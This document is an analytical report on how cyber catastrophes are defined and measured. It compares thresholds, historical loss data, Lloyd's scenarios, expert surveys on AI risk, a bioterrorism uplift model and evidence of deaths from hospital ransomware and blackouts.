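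People who study past cyberattacks need lower thresholds, or they would have almost nothing to study. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) includes events that cost at least $800 million and hit many victims. Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco measure losses against the size of the economy, according to *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* (The Loop). The sceptic James Lewis counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes casualties and destruction (*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2020).

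| Who draws the line | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer | $800 million, across many victims | No test |
| SB 53 | More than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Eling, Elvedi and Falco | 0.2–2% of GDP | No test |
| OpenAI ("severe harm") | $100 billion | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than $100 billion | More than 1 million killed |
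| Lewis | Destruction, with no figure | Casualties, with no figure |
| Forecasting tournament | No test | 800 million killed |

One event can pass some of these tests and fail others. NotPetya cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, which easily passes Johansmeyer's test but is only a tenth of OpenAI's figure. Even if an AI model had contributed to the attack, it might not pass SB 53's test, because much of the cost came from interrupted business rather than damaged property. The attack cost Ukraine about 0.5% of GDP, according to the country's finance minister, and the world about 0.01%, so by Eling's measure it was a catastrophe for Ukraine but not for the world.

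Deaths raise a similar problem. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ransomware killed 69 to 76 patients in Medicare, America's public insurance for older people, between 2016 and 2021. That total is above SB 53's threshold of 50, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and *Hacked to Pieces* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 separate attacks on hospitals in those years. The average was about one death per attack, so these figures don't show that any single incident passed the threshold.

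Even within one definition, the financial and death thresholds can represent very different amounts of harm. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as roughly equal to $100 billion, or about $8 million each. At that rate, the million deaths in the Delphi study's definition would equal about $8 trillion, 80 times its financial threshold. An expensive cyberattack that kills nobody can therefore qualify much more easily than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

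### Speed, reach and repair

The next table compares cyberattacks with three other kinds of catastrophe. The entries for nuclear war use Lewis's rough figures for deaths.

| | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Natural disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Few confirmed, dozens estimated | Millions | Hundreds of thousands from one bomb on a city, tens of millions in a large exchange | Up to hundreds of thousands |
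| Reversibility | Usually high, if backups survive | Economies recover, often over years | Very low | Rebuilding takes months or years |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours | Seconds to months |
| Reach | Anywhere that runs the same software | Worldwide | The countries at war, and possibly the world's climate and food supply | Usually one region |
| Precedents | About one costly event a year, none with mass deaths | Several in the past century | Two bombs, in one war | Many every year |
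| Data | Poor | Good on spread, less certain on deaths | Very little, so mostly models | Long and detailed |

Cyberattacks spread quickly, but the damage is often easy to undo. WannaCry reached computers around the world within hours, far faster than any virus spreads between people. A software fix can spread just as fast. Johansmeyer calls this reversibility a natural limit on losses and contrasts it with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places in need of physical repair, some of which were hard to reach.

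Some damage from a cyberattack is permanent. Nobody can take back a stolen secret, and NotPetya's victims could not recover files they had not backed up. A cyberattack can also hit every region at once. After a hurricane, repair crews drive in from neighbouring states, but they could not be spared if a cyberattack had caused the same emergency at home.

### What past losses can show

Johansmeyer found 24 cyber events since 1998 that meet his threshold. The table groups them by date and totals his loss estimates in 2025 dollars.

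| Period | Events | Total loss | Largest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | SoBig, $73 billion |
| 2007–2008 | 3 | $39 billion | Storm Worm, $17.5 billion |
| 2013–2024 | 7 | $24 billion | NotPetya, $13 billion |

More than 80% of the losses came before 2005, and two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about 40% of the total. Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have become rarer and less severe as the internet has matured. Their number may have risen slightly in recent years, an increase that The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes as manageable. Three of the seven latest events happened in 2024, but Johansmeyer estimates that each cost less than $2 billion.

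Natural disasters cost far more than cyber catastrophes. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts the economic cost of natural disasters in 2024 alone at $636 billion, against about $350 billion for all cyber catastrophes since 1998. Other estimates for natural disasters that year are about half as high, but even those nearly equal the cyber total.

Johansmeyer acknowledges the weaknesses of his data. He had 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that listed the "worst viruses" without citing sources for their numbers. One firm, Mi2g, is the only source for eight events, and critics accused it of spreading fear. For a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer picked $1 billion. There is also a discrepancy in the published tables, where the totals for his four categories of event add up to $378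 billion but the individual events add up to $356 billion.

The list also includes the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which was an accident. Johansmeyer puts its cost at $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's estimate.

Johansmeyer argues that these problems do not undermine his main conclusion, because most of his sources had reasons to exaggerate and the totals are still small. This is a good argument about the events on the list, but the list leaves out attacks on single victims and ordinary cybercrime, however large their total, and does not cover deaths.

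The 28-year record is also too short to rule out rare disasters. None of the 24 events cost $100 billion, but if an attack that costly had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing none in 28 years. And if AI has changed what attackers can do, the earlier years are a poor guide to the later ones.

### Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

Past losses don't reliably predict correlated losses, so insurers also build accumulation scenarios, which describe a plausible disaster and add up the losses it would cause.

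The best-known cyber example comes from Lloyd's (2023), which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on an imagined attack on a major financial payments system. It would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. This figure is a weighted average of three versions:

| Version | How often Lloyd's expects it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
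| Major | Once in 30 years | 3.32% |
| Severe | Once in 200 years | 0.50% |
| Extreme | Once in 1,000 years | 0.12% |

The loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme. The expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability, is $140 billion.

The period this expected loss covers is unclear. Lloyd's describes the percentages as probabilities over the next five years, which would make the expected loss $28 billion a year. But an event expected once in 30 years has a 3.3% chance of happening in one year and about a 16% chance in five. If the percentages are annual, the expected loss is $140 billion a year. Even the lower figure is about twice the average annual loss in Johansmeyer's record since 1998, and over ten times the average since 2013.

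Lloyd's has used the same approach for other disasters, so its figures are easier to compare with each other than with anyone else's. Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion, with an expected loss of $396 billion. For extreme weather that disrupts food and water supplies, it estimated a lower cost of $5 trillion but a higher expected loss of $711 billion.

| Scenario | Average loss over five years | Expected loss | Implied probability |
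|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion | 4% |
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $396 billion | 3% |
| Extreme weather | $5 trillion | $711 billion | 14% |

The pandemic is about as likely as the cyberattack in these estimates but would cost four times as much. Lloyd's estimates that a geopolitical conflict would cost $14.5 trillion, slightly more than the pandemic. Only a solar storm, at $2.4 trillion, would cost less than the cyberattack. All these figures are for lost GDP, so the millions of deaths a pandemic or war might cause count only through their effect on the economy.

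A scenario can include effects that no past event has had, such as businesses failing because they cannot pay each other. Its weakness is that nobody has to show that the attack is possible. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's acknowledged such attacks "have never been seen". Johansmeyer finds it hard to give much credibility to predictions that extrapolate so far from so little data. The scenario is probably more useful for testing whether an insurer could survive such a loss than for estimating how likely the loss is.

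### What 272 experts expect from AI

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would adopt practical and cost-effective ones.

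The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 10% or less |

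The category "weapons and cyberattacks" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the five scores were nearly identical. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included this category, more than chose any other.

The study gives no figure for cyberattacks alone. The category that includes them also covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and an expert who gave it a 21% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of an engineered virus. It also overlaps with the "dangerous capabilities" category, which includes AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The results support the claim that experts rank this group of risks near the top, but they don't show where cyberattacks would rank without the weapons.

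The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Some panelists had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, either because the five-year period is very dangerous or because they tend to give high estimates.

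But the loss record does not refute these estimates. A 21% chance over five years is a little under 5% a year, and at that rate there could easily have been no $100 billion attack since 1998. The estimates depend at least as much on how catastrophe is defined as on which experts are asked. Tournament forecasters gave probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but they were forecasting events that kill 800 million people.

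A survey like this can compare very different harms on one scale, including harms that can't be measured in money. It cannot show how a catastrophe would happen, and two experts who give the same number may have different disasters in mind.

### The same method applied to bioterrorism

Righetti's report on bioterrorism avoids that problem by describing in detail one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Like his later work with Halstead on worms, the report is meant to convert an AI test result into expected harm.

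Righetti assumes a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He also assumes that AI can help plan an attack. His model then combines the number of people able to carry out an attack, the share who would try, the share the authorities would stop, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
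|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths, median of 11 reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. Halstead and Righetti's hypothetical AI adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss from worms, so by these estimates the biological risk is 10 to 100 times larger.

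That ratio is only a rough guide. The two reports assume different AI abilities, and nobody has shown that AI would reach both at the same time. The worm report also leaves out deaths, and the bioterrorism report leaves out economic damage. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with the AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

Still, there is good reason to expect a large gap, since in Righetti's model an epidemic that takes off kills about 2.5 million people, while even a very bad worm mostly costs money. An epidemic can therefore be much less likely than a worm and still cause more expected harm. In both reports, AI increases risk largely by giving many more people an ability that few now have. The method makes it easy to see which assumptions produce the result, but it leaves out every route to disaster outside the chosen scenario, such as a state's biological weapons programme or an attack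 on a payments system.

### The sceptics' case

Lewis argues that cyber catastrophe is "entirely imaginary". People have predicted one since the mid-1990s, and none has happened. He recalls that a man who wrote one early warning later admitted hoping to scare people into action.

His explanation begins with motives. Criminals want money, and destroying a power station earns them little. States mostly want secrets or political influence. They keep their attacks below the level that would start a war, because a catastrophic attack on the United States would bring an equally catastrophic response. They cannot be sure of staying anonymous, and most are unwilling to take the risk.

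Attackers may also have little reason to change their methods. At a meeting of about 50 experts in July 2025, one participant said that criminals were making plenty of money without AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). The participants broadly agreed that attackers were adopting AI gradually.

Lasting damage is also hard to cause. To affect a whole country, an attacker has to hit a few central systems or many small ones at the same time. Water companies seldom keep enough chemicals to poison a large river, and the water would quickly dilute any that were released. People also repair damage. Bombing in the Second World War hardened civilian resistance, and factories resumed work, although pre-war planners had expected it to destroy morale and production.

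Cyber weapons are hard to control, as Russia found when NotPetya hit Russian companies. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Max Smeets, who calls them "short-lived" because their ability to cause harm declines quickly, whereas a rifle from the 1950s still works. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares past blackouts and concludes that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to cut off power to tens of millions of people. The blackouts that cyberattacks have caused so far were smaller and easier to fix than people had feared.

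Much of this argument still holds. Unlike warnings based only on technical ability, it explains why thousands of capable attackers have not caused a disaster.

The argument about attackers' ability has weakened the most. Lewis wrote in 2020 that non-state actors and most states could not cause physical damage, and that yearly predictions to the contrary had always been wrong. Since then, AI models have completed the hardened Zero Energy range for less than $200, and have sometimes completed Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. These results make past failures weaker evidence about the future, though neither proves that a criminal could wreck a real power station. Experts at the 2025 meeting were also describing the period before the PaperCut campaign and the attacks that Google calls fully automated.

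Deterrence is a good reason to expect restraint from governments, but less so from small groups that hope to remain anonymous or do not care about punishment. AI could increase the number of such groups able to attack.

### Deaths in hospitals

Lewis also wrote that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack, which is no longer a reasonable reading of the evidence. The deaths also count against the argument about motives, because ransomware gangs attack hospitals for money. Straw and colleagues describe a shift from stealing patients' data to disrupting their care, which puts more pressure on a hospital to pay.

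McGlave and colleagues produced the best evidence on deaths. They linked a database of ransomware attacks to Medicare records and looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. They compared the change in these patients' death rate with the change at hospitals elsewhere in the same state.

In an early version of the paper, the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, which was not quite statistically significant. A comparison with hospitals attacked later put the increase at 1.2 points, or 36%, which is about one extra death for every 80 patients. The published version puts the increase at 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

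However, the early version found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died in hospital may have been so ill that they would have died soon anyway, or the attack may have delayed their discharge, so they died there instead of at home. The sample may also have been too small to detect an effect. The estimate of 69 to 76 deaths is therefore less certain than its narrow range implies, though it also excludes patients without Medicare.

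Straw and colleagues report that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, led to 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by WannaCry had higher mortality scores in 2017. WannaCry may not have caused the difference, since hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems too.

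### Deaths in long blackouts

Nobody has linked many deaths to a blackout caused by a cyberattack, but blackouts with other causes show what a long one could do. Lewis uses the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States as his model of an attack on the grid and writes that no one died in it. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City alone, although power returned within a couple of days.

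Longer blackouts have been much deadlier. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power in freezing weather. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, which left some areas without electricity for months. The cold and the hurricane caused some of these deaths directly, so the figures overstate the toll of the blackouts alone.

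A cyberattack would usually leave power lines standing, which should make repairs faster. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off power for about three hours. A cyber blackout would probably need to last days, or come during extreme heat or cold, to kill as many people as the Texas blackout did. A death toll as high as Puerto Rico's would be far below the Delphi study's million deaths but many times SB 53's threshold.

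### Many failures at once, and attacks during other disasters

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from attacks that left nearby organisations unharmed. When ransomware hit an American hospital, nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths among the nearby hospitals' patients. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, which found that at hospitals near one that was attacked, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The exact figures are uncertain because such patients are few, but they are also the patients most at risk from short delays in treatment.

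If an attack disabled every hospital in a city, there would be no neighbouring hospitals to help. Rural areas are already nearer to that position. The nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural victims than for urban ones.

Repair crews can also restore only so many sites at once, so lost time can grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose that specialists can restore 100 sites a day. If 1,000 sites fail, the average site waits about five days, for a total of 5,000 lost days. If 10,000 fail, the average wait is about 50 days and the total is 500,000, so ten times as many failures cause a hundred times as much lost time. A fix that installs itself over the internet avoids this problem, but someone has to repair a machine that cannot start, as was the case for many machines after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

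The attacks on Minnesota's water systems show that attackers can disrupt many small utilities in one campaign. The attacks also support part of the sceptics' case, because staff limited the harm. The harm might have been greater if the same staff had also been dealing with a flood.

War weakens the argument from deterrence, since a country already under attack has less retaliation to fear. Lewis accepts that Iran might use cyberattacks to cause major damage once it had decided on a major armed conflict with the United States. In such a war, an attacker might cut communications or power for a few hours to help a physical attack succeed, and a quick repair would come too late. The harm added by the cyberattack would be hard to separate from the rest of the war's harm, and might be small by comparison. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* cites an estimate of about $100 billion for physical damage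 in Ukraine in the first year after Russia's 2022 invasion. Yearly cyber losses worldwide have reached that level only once.

Criminals have already taken advantage of another disaster, the COVID-19 pandemic. McGlave and colleagues report that attacks on healthcare increased sharply during the pandemic, and that documents from a large ransomware group showed a strategy of targeting hospitals while they were under strain.
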